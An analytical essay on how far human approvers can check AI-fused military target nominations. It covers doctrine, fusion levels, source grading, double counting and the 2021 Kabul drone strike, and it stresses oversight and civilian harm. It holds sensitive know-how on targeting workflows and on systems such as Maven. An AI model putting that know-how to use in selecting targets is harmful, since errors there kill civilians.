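# What human approvers can and cannot check in machine-fused target nominations

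## What a target nomination contains and what its approver sees

In military targeting, armed forces choose what to attack, match a weapon or other means to it, and assess the result. A target can be a building, a person, a piece of equipment, an organisation or something that exists only on a computer network. A target nomination is a formal proposal to attack a target, with supporting evidence. The approver has the authority to accept or reject it. Analysts and other staff prepare nominations, and software now does part of that work.

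US targeting doctrine, set out in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), describes a cycle of six phases. A commander sets aims and priorities. Staff develop targets that fit them, work out which weapons would suit, and give the commander a list to decide on. Units then plan and carry out the attacks, and analysts assess the damage. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, drew a similar outline from American, NATO and Australian doctrine. According to Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine in April 2026 that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets, so some details may have changed since 2018.

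### One nomination, from collection to approval

In an invented example, an army is searching for its enemy's rocket stores, and its analysts suspect a vehicle repair garage at the edge of a town.

During collection, the first step, a satellite photographs covered trucks at the garage on several nights. A listening post records a phone call in which a man speaking a regional dialect mentions "long pipes". Phone network records place a handset near the garage on four nights out of ten, and analysts link that handset to an enemy supply officer. A drone passes over twice after midnight, and its operators see nobody on foot. A different team holds each of these items.

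A targeteer, a specialist who develops targets, then puts the garage forward and opens an electronic target folder. The folder's web pages and links hold the intelligence, planning and legal material on one target. Staff file it under an alphanumeric identifier from a national database, which for a fixed site is usually its Basic Encyclopedia number. The garage already has a number because someone entered it eleven years ago as an army vehicle depot in the Modernized Integrated Database, the authoritative US record that staff use to develop targets.

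Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), only accounts with a "responsible producer" code can create, change or delete records in the controlled part of the database. A targeteer without that code who doubts the depot entry can file a change request and wait for a review. According to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online*, the standards also include guidelines for citing sources in a folder, so a reader with the folder and the right permissions should be able to trace a claim part of the way back to its source.

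The next two checks have similar names. The first, vetting, checks the intelligence, such as whether the place really is a rocket store. National intelligence agencies do it, and only when the commander asks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets that are at high risk of mischaracterisation or have a possible civilian use as well as a military one. They advise against vetting everything, since that would strain the agencies and take effort away from the risky cases. A nomination can therefore reach its approver before any outside agency has examined the evidence. Even if the agencies doubt the intelligence, the commander may still attack. In this case, the commander asks for vetting because the garage has an obvious civilian use, and the agencies answer that a rocket store is "probable".

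In validation, a board or similar body considers whether striking the garage would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. It relies on the targeteers' description of the garage, so it can answer yes to each of these questions and still be wrong about the garage.

The law of war requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. This duty is part of a wider obligation to take precautions in attack. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) examines how armed forces put that obligation into practice through the targeting cycle.

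Once the board has validated the garage as a target, the garage goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if there are limits on how forces may attack it. The air component then nominates it for attack in a particular period, and specialists choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians and their property. Under the doctrine, staff then write target briefs that summarise the target folders. The commander normally receives a summary of the whole plan, with a draft list of targets in order of priority to approve, amend or reject. The brief for the garage, and the material behind it, might look like this.

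| Line in the brief | Material behind it | Who has examined that material |
|---|---|---|
| Covered trucks arrive at night | Fourteen satellite images | An imagery analyst |
| Intercept confirms rockets on site | One call about "long pipes", translated by machine | A signals analyst |
| Enemy supply officer visits | Location records of one handset | A signals analyst, who accepted the software's match |
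| Former army depot | A database record eleven years old | Its writer, who has since left |
| No civilians present at night | Two drone passes | A drone crew |
| Rocket store, confidence 0.87 | The output of a model trained on earlier sites | Nobody, beyond reading the number |

The man on the phone never said "rockets". The word was added somewhere between the recording and the brief, and a commander who has only the brief cannot tell where.

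### How much time there is to check

The garage is a deliberate target, one that planners know about and schedule in advance. For air attacks, the standard planning cycle lasts 72 hours. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says that target development and nomination take about 24 of those hours, after which the list closes, 36 hours before the flying day begins. The folder may be months or years old by then, so in principle there is time to ask questions.

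Dynamic targets turn up during operations, usually within the current 24-hour period. For example, a drone crew might see men loading long tubes onto a truck behind the garage at two in the morning. The staff then work through a shorter sequence: find the target, fix its position and identity, track it, decide on the attack, engage, and assess. The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general standards of diligence to dynamic targets but accept that staff may describe them in less detail before the attack. When one aircraft carries both the sensors and the weapon, finding and fixing the target can happen almost at the same time, and the approval can be much shorter.

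The two routes expose an approver to different mistakes. The deliberate route allows more checking, but the material may be old. An out-of-date record is the most likely explanation so far for the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. On the dynamic route, the approver has fresh observations but hardly any time to consider other explanations for them. Planned targets also go through the dynamic steps on the day of the strike, when crews and staff confirm or cancel the earlier decision under the same time pressure.

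### What Maven Smart System does

A decision-support system is software that supplies information for a decision that a human formally makes. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish three things such software can do: describe a situation, predict what will happen and recommend an action. The best-known American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort that began in 2017 with software for sorting drone footage. By March 2026 every US regional command was using the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

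Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other feeds on one display. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that Maven replaced "eight or nine systems" that commanders had consulted. It also reports that from late 2024 Anthropic's language model Claude ran inside Maven, where users could generate lists of targets by type and rank them by importance. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic and turned to other suppliers. Maven can also propose which unit should strike and with what munition, and once a human approves, it can send the order to the artillery's command system.

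For the garage, a map would show the trucks, the handset, the old depot record and the model's score together at one point. To place them there, a person or software has already judged that the handset was inside the garage and not in the bakery next door, and that the depot in the record is the same building.

Software of this kind can show its evidence. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, sketch a system that gives analysts a ranked list of targets, each with its confidence level, its sourcing and an estimate of collateral damage. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe an older way of working, in which air planners used spreadsheets and slides, often in separate copies because of classification or poor communications. A site might move to the no-strike list in one copy and remain a target in another. A shared display should make cross-checking easier, but Mikolic-Torreira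 and Probasco expect that it may also make people less inclined to cross-check, because they assume the system has already cross-checked everything.

### Three reasons why an approver cannot check

An approver is accountable for a nomination but cannot examine everything it is based on before approving it. This problem has three separate causes, and a remedy for one can do nothing about another.

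An approver may lack access to the evidence. Suppose the commander asks to hear the call about the pipes and learns that it belongs to a compartment, a restriction that limits classified material to named people. Someone would have to admit the commander to the compartment, or admit a person whose reading the commander will accept. High rank, more time or fluency in the dialect would not solve the problem. Access can also fail for ordinary reasons, such as when a file is on another network or only one unit holds a spreadsheet.

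An approver may have the evidence but lack the time or skill to assess it. The approver can open all fourteen satellite images of the garage, but reviewing them takes a while, and telling a truck full of rockets from a truck full of tyres takes training. In Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional step-by-step account of a strike, an analyst has three minutes to review all the evidence against a man. The original text of an intercepted message is on the screen, but the analyst cannot read the dialect and the duty translator is unavailable. More access would not help this analyst, but a translator, a longer deadline or a shorter queue would. Time and skill can replace each other only up to a point. An expert may need minutes where a novice needs days, but an analyst who doesn't know the dialect cannot learn it before the trucks leave.

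The last cause is an inference that no one could trace, whatever their clearance, training or patience. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) contrasts older rule-based aids with systems that learn from data. A rule-based aid might calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and anyone can redo the calculation. In a learned system, the path from input to output is often hard to follow, even with all the inputs in view. The garage's 0.87 came from a learned system. The system's engineers could list what went into the model and describe how they trained it, and still be unable to explain why this garage scored 0.87 and a similar one 0.40. A high score also doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since image classifiers can report wrong answers with high confidence, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out.

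Opening files or extending deadlines does little to help an approver check such a score. The army can test the model on sites whose real use it later established and learn how often a score near 0.87 was right. Or the approver can ignore the score and consider whether the trucks, the call, the handset and the old record justify an attack without it. If they do not, the approver should at least know that the nomination depends on the model.

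These problems look alike to the approver, who in each case sees a line of text without the evidence behind it. More time would not solve them all. An extra hour on the garage would help with the satellite images, but it would not open the compartment or explain the 0.87. The phone call combines all three problems, since it is restricted, it is in a dialect the commander does not speak, and the English version came from a translation model. Even with access to the compartment, the commander would not understand the call in its original language.

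### What was already there before AI

Long before this software existed, commanders relied on work they had not seen. The target brief saves them from reading the folder, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco count reliance on staffs among the ordinary ways people hand off mental work. Staffs also structured the commander's choice in advance by deciding which targets to put forward, which is what Rosen and Anderson-Samways object to in decision-support systems.

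Claims that machine-fused nominations are new concern their volume, speed and authorship. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that the scale and pace of operations appear new in the Iran war, since AI had already been part of targeting for nearly a decade. Fortune (2026) reported that getting from reconnaissance to a bombing mission could take up to six months in the Second World War and in Vietnam, while Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said in March 2026 that AI tools can turn processes of hours or days into seconds. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people the targeting work that had taken about 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. This comparison doesn't show how much checking has been lost, because it is unclear how many of the 2,000 examined the evidence critically, but it does mean that far fewer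 people might notice something odd about a target.

Volume and speed make the shortage of time and skill worse, but they have little to do with compartments, which are as much a problem in a slow war as in a fast one. The lack of a human author is a stronger reason to think that machine fusion creates a new problem. A commander can call the analyst who wrote "probable" and hear about doubts that did not fit in the brief, but no analyst wrote the score of 0.87. This is still a difference of degree, because the person who entered the garage as a depot eleven years ago has left, and if the entry came without notes, the commander cannot ask about that either.

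## Tracing a nomination back to its sources

To question a line in the garage brief, the commander has to trace it back to what a camera, a receiver or a person first recorded. For each claim, the commander needs to know the original source, the date of collection, how reliable the source is, how credible this particular item is, and every processing step between the source and the brief. Reliability and credibility are separate because a reliable source can pass on false information.

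For the phone call, the brief gives only "Intercept confirms rockets on site". A full entry might show that a listening post recorded the call nine days before the brief, on a line nobody had monitored before, and that the content is possibly true. It might also show that software transcribed the recording, a translation model put it into English, and an analyst summarised the English and changed "long pipes" to "rockets". With that entry, the commander would know whom to telephone.

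### What each level of fusion leaves behind

Software can combine data as raw signals, as features or as finished judgements. The earlier it combines them, the harder they are to separate.

Suppose two radars watch the road past the garage, and each records an echo too faint to count as a vehicle. Signal-level fusion aligns the two recordings and adds them together, which partly cancels the noise and makes a truck detectable. An engineer can examine each recording later if the army keeps both, but nobody can recover them from the sum alone, just as nobody can tell whether a total of seven came from three and four or from one and six.

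Feature-level fusion first reduces each sensor's data to a few measurements, such as a truck's length from a satellite image and its engine heat from an infrared camera. The software then compares the combined list with the patterns of known vehicles. If the system stores the list, an analyst can see that the length came from the satellite. But the analyst cannot reconstruct the image from "11 metres", so won't notice if a shadow made the truck look longer or if its cover carried the name of a tyre company.

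In decision-level fusion, each team or model produces its own verdict, and the software combines only the verdicts by a vote or a weighted sum. This is the easiest level to trace, because an approver can identify and contact the analyst who called the trucks military. However, the verdict doesn't include the analyst's reasons or doubts. If the system accepts only "military" or "civilian", an analyst who is 55% sure casts the same vote as one who is 95% sure.

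Combining sensor data late also reduces accuracy. If two radars each pick up an echo too faint to count as a detection, both report "nothing seen" and the software misses the truck, whereas adding the echoes together would have revealed it. An engineer who wants the best detector therefore has a reason to combine the data early, even though this leaves the approver with fewer questions to ask.

### Taking a fused result apart

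Some fused results are easy to undo if the system has kept its inputs. A track, for example, is a running estimate of where an object is, which software updates whenever a sensor reports. Suppose a drone camera places a truck 40 metres from the road, with a typical error of 5 metres, and a radar places it at 100 metres, with a typical error of 20. A standard method weights each reading x by one over the square of its error σ:

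estimate = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) ÷ (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²) = (40/25 + 100/400) ÷ (1/25 + 1/400) ≈ 43.5 metres

With a log of the readings, an analyst can remove the radar's contribution and recover the other sensor's reading of 40 metres. This would be worth doing here because the two readings are 60 metres apart, while the sensors' errors would typically put them only about 20 metres apart. There may be two trucks. The display would show 43.5 metres with an error of about 4.9 metres, which looks better than either sensor alone. An analyst couldn't detect the mismatch from this combined error, because its formula uses only the sensors' errors and gives 4.9 whether or not the readings agree. Tracking software normally tests for a mismatch before it combines readings, but a cut-off of three times the typical gap would accept this pair.

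A commander can break down a weighted score in the same way. Suppose a scoring system gives the garage three points for the trucks, four for the call, two for the handset and one for the old depot record, and nominates any site with eight or more. The garage has ten. It would still qualify if only the handset or only the depot record were removed. Removing the call would lower the score the most, to six, so the commander knows to check the call first.

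The model behind the garage's 0.87 does not add up points. A learned model of this kind passes its inputs through layers of calculation, and each layer mixes the results of the one before. The numbers in the middle form a learned representation, in which no part belongs to the phone or to the satellite. An input's effect can also depend on the others. Suppose, to keep the sums small, that the model used only the trucks and the handset and gave these scores:

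| Inputs present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Trucks only | 0.30 |
| Handset only | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.87 |

The handset adds 0.57 to the score if the trucks are already in the model and 0.20 if they are not. One convention, the Shapley value, averages an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added, which here gives 0.385 to each. This divides credit fairly, but it does not show the commander whether the garage would have qualified without the handset. Running the model again without the handset does show this, since the score falls to 0.30.

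Rerunning the model without the handset data is a useful test, but it has limits. The model may require some value in place of the data, and "no visits", "unknown" and "as many visits as an average garage" can produce different scores. With 20 inputs, there are more than a million combinations to try. Even a clear result shows only that the score depends on the handset, not why.

### What people leave out

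People lose source information too, usually for sensible reasons such as saving the reader's time. The UK Ministry of Defence's doctrine *JDP 2-00 (4th Edition)* (2024) lets staff in a hurry send out unprocessed material with a caveat that it may not be reliable, and requires intelligence products to include a note when a deadline cut the processing short. But the caveat is attached to the report, so an analyst who copies one line into a target folder must remember to copy the caveat as well.

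Uncertainty is easier to lose in a database field than in a written summary, because a writer can keep "possibly" in a sentence but may not find it in a menu. In the fictional strike that Airwars describes, software scores residents from 1 to 10 for their likelihood of belonging to the opposing army, and classifies everyone who scores seven or above as a member. The man in the story scores exactly seven, but someone who sees only the word "member" would not know that. If one of his points came from a mistranslated post, a better translation would have put him below the threshold.

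Language models now do some of the summarising, and they can invent details as well as drop them. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies, mostly about AI for analysing public information and cyber threats. More than 20 of the studies named invented content as a concern, but only one measured how often a complete open-source intelligence system produced it. The rate was 4%, under favourable conditions that other researchers could not reproduce. That is too little evidence to estimate how often a machine-written target summary contains something no source reported.

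### Four inputs become one sentence

Suppose the army's software now turns the garage material into a single line for the map display. It starts from four inputs, which people and software have already simplified.

| Input | What the first record contained | What reached the model |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Covered trucks on several nights, "possibly military" | Vehicle type: military |
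| Phone call | A man mentions "long pipes" in a regional dialect | Rockets mentioned: yes |
| Handset records | A phone near the garage on four nights out of ten, linked to a supply officer | Visits by enemy officer: 4 |
| Database record | An army vehicle depot, entered eleven years ago | Military site: yes |

The model returns a score of 0.87, and a language model writes: "Active rocket store used by enemy supply unit, confidence 0.87." The word "rocket" comes from the analyst's reading of the call, and "active" comes from the trucks and the handset. "Supply unit" comes from one officer's phone, which the officer may not have been carrying. The sentence omits the depot record, which may have raised the score.

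A commander who has only this sentence can no longer ask:

- whether the trucks and the handset were there on the same nights
- what the man on the phone said, and what else "long pipes" could mean in a garage that might also fit exhausts
- whether the imagery analyst recognised military trucks or chose the nearest option in a menu
- how far the handset's recorded position could be from its real one
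- whether the score would still be high without the depot record
- whether any source pointed the other way
- whether the analyst had seen the depot record before deciding that the trucks were military

The commander could ask the analysts some of these questions if the sentence named the analysts. Answering the others requires the original files. If the system has replaced "possibly military" with "military" and kept no earlier version, even the analysts may be unable to answer.

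### The case for fusing anyway

A commander could not watch the raw feeds instead. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery, receives millions of machine detections a day, its director Frank Whitworth said in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (2025). He also described an Army ambition for units to make a thousand decisions in an hour about which targets to choose and which to dismiss. One person making all of them would have 3.6 seconds for each. According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the agency's Maven software directs analysts to unusual activity in near real time, and its models match or exceed human performance at detecting, classifying and tracking objects.

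Fusion can also reveal things that no single source contains. A listening post may measure the direction of a radio transmitter but not its distance. A second post elsewhere measures another direction, and the transmitter is where the two lines cross. The UK Ministry of Defence advises analysts to use as wide a range of sources as the task needs, partly because an enemy finds it harder to deceive several kinds of collection at once. Combining sources can clear a site as well. If the trucks' number plates matched a tyre wholesaler's delivery records, the commander would have good reason to take the garage off the list.

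This is a strong case for combining data, but it doesn't justify discarding the record of the inputs. It would be enough for the commander to be able to trace one doubtful word, such as "rocket", back to the recording, without examining every image.

### The standards meant to keep the trail

NATO's grading system covers two of the commander's five needs. An analyst separately grades the source with a letter and the information with a number.

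| Letter | How reliable the source is | Number | How credible the information is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely | 1 | Other sources confirm it |
| B | Usually | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Too little to judge by | 6 | Too little to judge by |

An improbable report from a usually reliable source is B5, and a confirmed one from an unreliable source is E1. The UK Ministry of Defence stresses that F6 means there is too little information to judge, not that the report is worthless, and that analysts should revise grades as more information comes in. The garage call would probably start as F3, since the line is new and the content is possibly true. A rating of 1 is meaningful only if the confirming sources are independent.

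The grades look more exact than they are. The scale attaches no number to "usually reliable", so one analyst might give a B to a source that is right 90% of the time and another to one that is right 70% of the time. Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, argued that such methods mask subjective judgement instead of guiding it, and proposed more flexible guidelines that depend on context. Even so, the commander would have learned more from an F3 beside the call than from "confirms".

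The table also has no rule for combining a B2 image, an F3 call and an old database entry into one grade for a fused claim. A model's reliability is hard to express as a single letter because the model might do well on desert depots and badly on garages in towns. If nobody has tested it on garages, its grade for them should be F, whatever its score.

In the United States, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, sets the equivalent rules. Its Directive 203 covers how analysts reason and write. The directive grew out of a law that drew on the inquiries into the September 11 attacks and into intelligence on weapons of mass destruction (Belfer Center, 2024). ODNI introduced the standards in 2007 and reapproved them in June 2023, according to its *IC Analytic Standards*.

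The directive, published as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources and methods, consider other explanations, and separate information from assumptions and judgements. In the garage case, "long pipes" is information, but it is an assumption that the officer was carrying the handset and a judgement that the pipes are rockets. The one-line summary presents all three in the same way.

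Directive 203 also defines probability words. "Probable" means 55 to 80%, while a likelihood of 0.87 would be "very likely", so the agencies that called the garage a probable rocket store were less sure than 0.87 suggests. Allies' scales differ slightly. For example, "unlikely" means 20 to 45% in the American standard but about 25 to 35% in the British one. The directive separates likelihood from an analyst's confidence, which concerns how good the basis for the judgement is, and bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A reader who sees "confidence 0.87" cannot tell whether it means an 87% chance that the garage holds rockets or describes the quality of the evidence.

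ODNI's Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to add a numbered endnote wherever a judgement depends on a source. The note gives the originator, the date of issue and an identifier that lets a reader find the document. A short description covers matters such as the source's access, possible bias and the age of the information. ODNI also strongly encourages a summary of which sources matter most and which conflict.

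For the garage, such notes would solve much of the problem but not all of it. Each note gives the source's publication date, and the description needs to include the collection date only when the two differ significantly. Analysts should cite the most original source in a usable form. For the phone call, that might be the English translation, so the trail could end one step short of the recording. The endnote also has no separate field for processing steps.

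When a crisis or a time-sensitive or unit-level military operation leaves no time for full sourcing, the agency can issue the product without it and reissue it with the sources within 30 days. That delay is reasonable for the historical record, but if the target is a truck that will leave its garage before dawn, the approver may not see the citations until four weeks after the strike.

### Whether the standards reach machine output

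Directive 206 defines an analytic product broadly enough to include databases and graphics, but its sourcing rules apply only to the types of product that intelligence agencies put on a central list. A target folder or a map display is not covered unless an agency has listed that type. The directives bind intelligence agencies but not every headquarters that plans strikes. Even if an agency's report on the garage had perfect endnotes, a commander's staff could leave them all out of the brief.

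A newer directive, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires agencies to design their AI, "when relevant", so that staff can follow Directives 203 and 206. Staff must be able to challenge and reject the AI's recommendations. Agencies must also tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. The directive excludes AI that an agency's parent department supplies, but only if the AI is not for intelligence purposes and does not run on intelligence networks.

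NGA already labels some of its output in this way. Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* reported in June 2025 that the agency marks fully automated products as "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). The label shows whether software analysed the image, distributed the product, or both. Whitworth said it was meant to let commanders assess the product and perhaps ask more questions. The label supplies one of the missing processing steps, but a commander would still need the image's date and the model's track record on similar sites.

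The most detailed rules cover public and commercial information. Federal News Network reported that a standard from December 2024 sets out how to cite AI-generated reporting, including the output of classification models. According to Pangea Research, the citation must let a reader judge what the tool contributed; for an image classifier, it would include the training data, accuracy and confidence threshold. When a company resells someone else's data, analysts should also name the original owner and note any changes to the data. ODNI's *IC Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024) requires agencies to make reasonable efforts to find that original source. These rules would help with purchased satellite images or phone locations, but they do not cover intercepted calls.

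The 2025 directive more broadly requires agencies to maintain traceability between an AI system's inputs and outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". Listing the four garage inputs beside the 0.87 score is practicable and would let the commander see that one of them is eleven years old. The list would not show how much that input contributed to the score, and for a learned model there may be no single correct figure for that contribution.

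## Testing whether the sources are independent

Five of the six lines in the garage brief point towards rockets. A commander who cannot open the files will probably find that reassuring, and often rightly. If a camera, a listening post and an informant are independent and all indicate rockets, the most likely explanation is that there are rockets. The commander can also check a summary for agreement without extra clearance or knowledge of the dialect. But agreement is misleading when the sources agree for some other reason, for example because one of them copied another.

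### What three reports are worth

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence by how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an informant reports rockets at 80% of real rocket stores and, by mistake, at 8% of ordinary garages. A report from this informant has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 ÷ 0.08 = 10.

Suppose also that one in every 100 garages like this one holds rockets, so the odds before any report are 1 to 99. Each independent report multiplies the odds by its ratio. For three informants of the same quality:

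odds = (1/99) × 10 × 10 × 10 = 1000/99

probability = 1000 ÷ (1000 + 99) ≈ 91%

If the second and third informants only repeat the first, their reports will follow once the first exists, whether or not the garage holds rockets, so each has a ratio of 1. The odds that it holds rockets are then 10 to 99, a probability of 10 ÷ 109, or about 9%. The brief could look the same whether the three reports are independent or the last two repeat the first.

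Many real cases lie between full independence and pure copying. Suppose the later informants each repeat the first report half the time and otherwise find out for themselves. After a first report of rockets, the chance of a second is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.90 at a real store and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.54 at an ordinary garage. The likelihood ratios of the second and third reports each fall from 10 to about 1.7.

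| How often the later informants copy | Ratio of each later report | Probability of rockets after three reports |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 | 91% |
| One time in ten | 4.8 | 70% |
| Half the time | 1.7 | 22% |
| Always | 1 | 9% |

Even a little copying makes a second report much weaker evidence, because independent false reports are rare. Copying one time in ten raises the chance of a second false report from 8% to 17%, but the chance of a second true one only from 80% to 82%.

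The starting odds matter too. If half of all such garages held rockets, a single report would raise the probability to 91%, and it would matter much less whether the other two were copies.

Sources are independent, in the sense used here, if one mistaken report of rockets at an ordinary garage does not make another more likely. Reports about a real rocket store should agree even if the sources are independent, since they describe the same rockets. Two honest witnesses who have never met can still make the same mistake if both saw the same long exhaust pipes through the same window and took them for rockets.

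### How sources come to share mistakes

In circular reporting, a claim returns to its origin by another route and looks like confirmation. This can happen without anyone lying. Suppose the signals analyst sends an allied agency a summary containing the word "rockets". The ally repeats the claim in a weekly report and leaves out the source to protect it. The signals analyst then reads the report, concludes that the ally has also found rockets, and raises the credibility grade of the original call, even though there is no new evidence about the garage.

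Two models can also depend on the same sensor. If a vehicle detector and a site classifier both use the same satellite image, a misleading shadow can cause errors in both. In the garage brief, the model calculated its score of 0.87 from the trucks, the call, the handset and the depot record, so a commander who treats the score as a fifth piece of evidence counts the other four twice.

Models that use different sensors can still share errors if their developers trained them on the same labels. If analysts mislabelled several tyre warehouses as rocket stores, an image model and a phone-data model could both learn to flag tyre warehouses.

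The engineering textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives a similar list for robots, whose measurement streams may share noise, reuse the same map or prior assumption, or already contain each other's data.

People add dependence that is harder to trace. An imagery analyst who has heard about the "long pipes" may see a rocket truck where another analyst would see a delivery. The image is new evidence, but the analyst's reading of it partly depends on the call. Even a perfect record of sources would list a satellite and a listening post, which look independent.

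### How sensor engineers avoid double counting

Engineers who combine sensor data call this problem data incest or rumour propagation. Suppose station A measures a truck's position with a typical error of 20 metres and sends the estimate to station B, which has no reading of its own. B sends it back. If A treats the returning estimate as a new reading, the weighting formula for tracks cuts the stated error to 14 metres. A sends the result to B, which combines it with the copy it already holds and gets a stated error of 11.5 metres. If the exchange continues in this way, the stated error falls to 1.7 metres after eleven messages, although nobody has measured the truck again.

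The stations could avoid the problem by labelling each reading and counting it once, but fusion often removes the labels. In large networks, working out how every estimate depends on the others is generally impractical, according to *Low-Dimensional Topology of Information Fusion* (2014). A method called covariance intersection does without that knowledge. For a single measurement, where P is the square of the typical error, the two rules are:

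ordinary fusion: 1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂

covariance intersection: 1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂, with ω between 0 and 1

Ordinary fusion gives both estimates full weight. Covariance intersection gives them weights that add up to one, so a reading that arrives twice still counts once. When A's estimate comes back from B, both estimates have an error of 20 metres, and the fused estimate also has an error of 20 metres, whatever the weight ω.

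Covariance intersection can still gain from a second sensor if the two have different strengths. Suppose one drone locates a truck to within 5 metres east to west but only 20 metres north to south, and another drone does the reverse. Covariance intersection with equal weights gives an error of 6.9 metres in each direction. Ordinary fusion would give 4.9 metres, which is correct only if the drones' errors are independent. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) explains that the wider error is deliberate, because it remains safe when the correlation is unknown. This guarantee depends on each drone reporting its own error accurately.

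A commander could treat the three informants in the same way. If each report gets a one-third share, its ratio of 10 shrinks to the cube root of 10, and the three multiply to 10. The probability is then 9%, the same as for one report. But if the informants were independent, the probability should be 91%, and a commander who used 9% might leave alone rockets that later hit a town, so it is worth checking whether sources are independent before using the cautious rule.

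*Principles of Robot Autonomy* suggests two other methods. To avoid resending old information, stations can pass on only the difference between what they measured and what they expected. Engineers can also compare a system's stated errors with its actual errors. If it is wrong more often than predicted, it may have failed to account for a correlation.

### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

In the last days of the US evacuation from Afghanistan, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a family's courtyard in Kabul. Three days earlier, a bombing at the airport had killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians. US forces expected another attack by ISIS-K, the Islamic State affiliate responsible for the bombing.

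General Kenneth McKenzie, who headed US Central Command, said at a briefing that leaders had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats in the 36 hours before the strike, most of it from intercepted signals (transcript in U.S. Central Command, 2021). Some of it agreed with the drone surveillance and some conflicted with it. One report identified a compound where ISIS-K was planning attacks, and several mentioned a white Corolla. Up to six drones were watching the compound that morning, and at 8:52 a white Corolla stopped there.

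The type of car was weak evidence. Gregory (2023), in *Midnight's Victims*, quotes a 2013 news report in which the head of Kabul's traffic police said that Corollas made up 80% of the city's vehicles. If that was still true, seeing a Corolla would have a likelihood ratio of only 1 ÷ 0.80 = 1.25, even if the attackers were certain to use one. The colour would raise the ratio by an amount that depends on what share of Corollas were white.

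The stop at the compound was stronger evidence, if the analysts had the right building. McKenzie maintained that they did, and said militants fired rockets from there the next day. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike* (Khan, 2023) reported that the building was the home of the driver's boss and that the rockets came from about 200 metres away. Journalists identified the car used to launch the rockets as a white Toyota. The original intelligence may therefore have been right about the kind of car and only slightly wrong about the place.

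The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for Nutrition and Education International, a California-based aid group. Drones followed him for eight hours.

| What the drones showed | How the strike team read it | What Ahmadi was doing |
|---|---|---|
| Someone handed over a bag at the first stop | A match with the method of the airport bombing | Collecting his boss's laptop |
| The car made many stops across the city | An "erratic route" to avoid cameras | Running errands and driving colleagues |
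| Men loaded containers into the boot | Explosives | Taking water home during a shortage |
| Someone shut a gate behind the car, and someone ran across the courtyard | A staging point for the attack | Arriving home, where children ran out to meet him |

Khan's account of Central Command's investigation shows that these observations could also have had innocent explanations. Analysts judged that one package held explosives partly because of its "careful handling", but people also handle laptops carefully. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* describes the bag, the water and the car as ordinary things that the team treated as confirmation.

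One apparent confirmation did come from a separate source. At about the time the men were unloading bags and jugs, new intelligence indicated that an ISIS-K cell leader in Kabul was dropping off supplies. The match added little evidence, because many other drivers in the city must have been unloading something at that hour.

McKenzie said that over a day of watching "you begin to build probabilities", and cited the "cumulative force" of the intelligence, the car's position and the perceived urgency. Adding up evidence this way can mislead. If analysts judge each of ten acts to be twice as likely from a bomber as from an ordinary driver, the ratios multiply to 1,024, which would turn a 1% suspicion into 91%. But if ordinary drivers do these things just as often, each ratio is 1 and the suspicion should stay at 1%.

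McKenzie stressed that the strike was not rushed, since the team had spent eight hours checking what it saw against all available intelligence. But he also said the team had no time to study the target's normal pattern of life. More hours would have helped if the team had used them to look for innocent explanations. The Corolla's stop at the aid group's office had such an explanation, but according to Just Security, the team did not know what the building was. A list of aid offices would have given the team evidence that did not depend on the original tip.

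The missile struck at 4:53 in the afternoon. According to Center for Civilians in Conflict's *Responding to Kabul Strike Investigation, CIVIC Calls for Overdue Changes*, it killed:

- Zemari Ahmadi and his children Zamir, 20, Faisal, 16, and Farzad, 10
- his cousin Naser, 30
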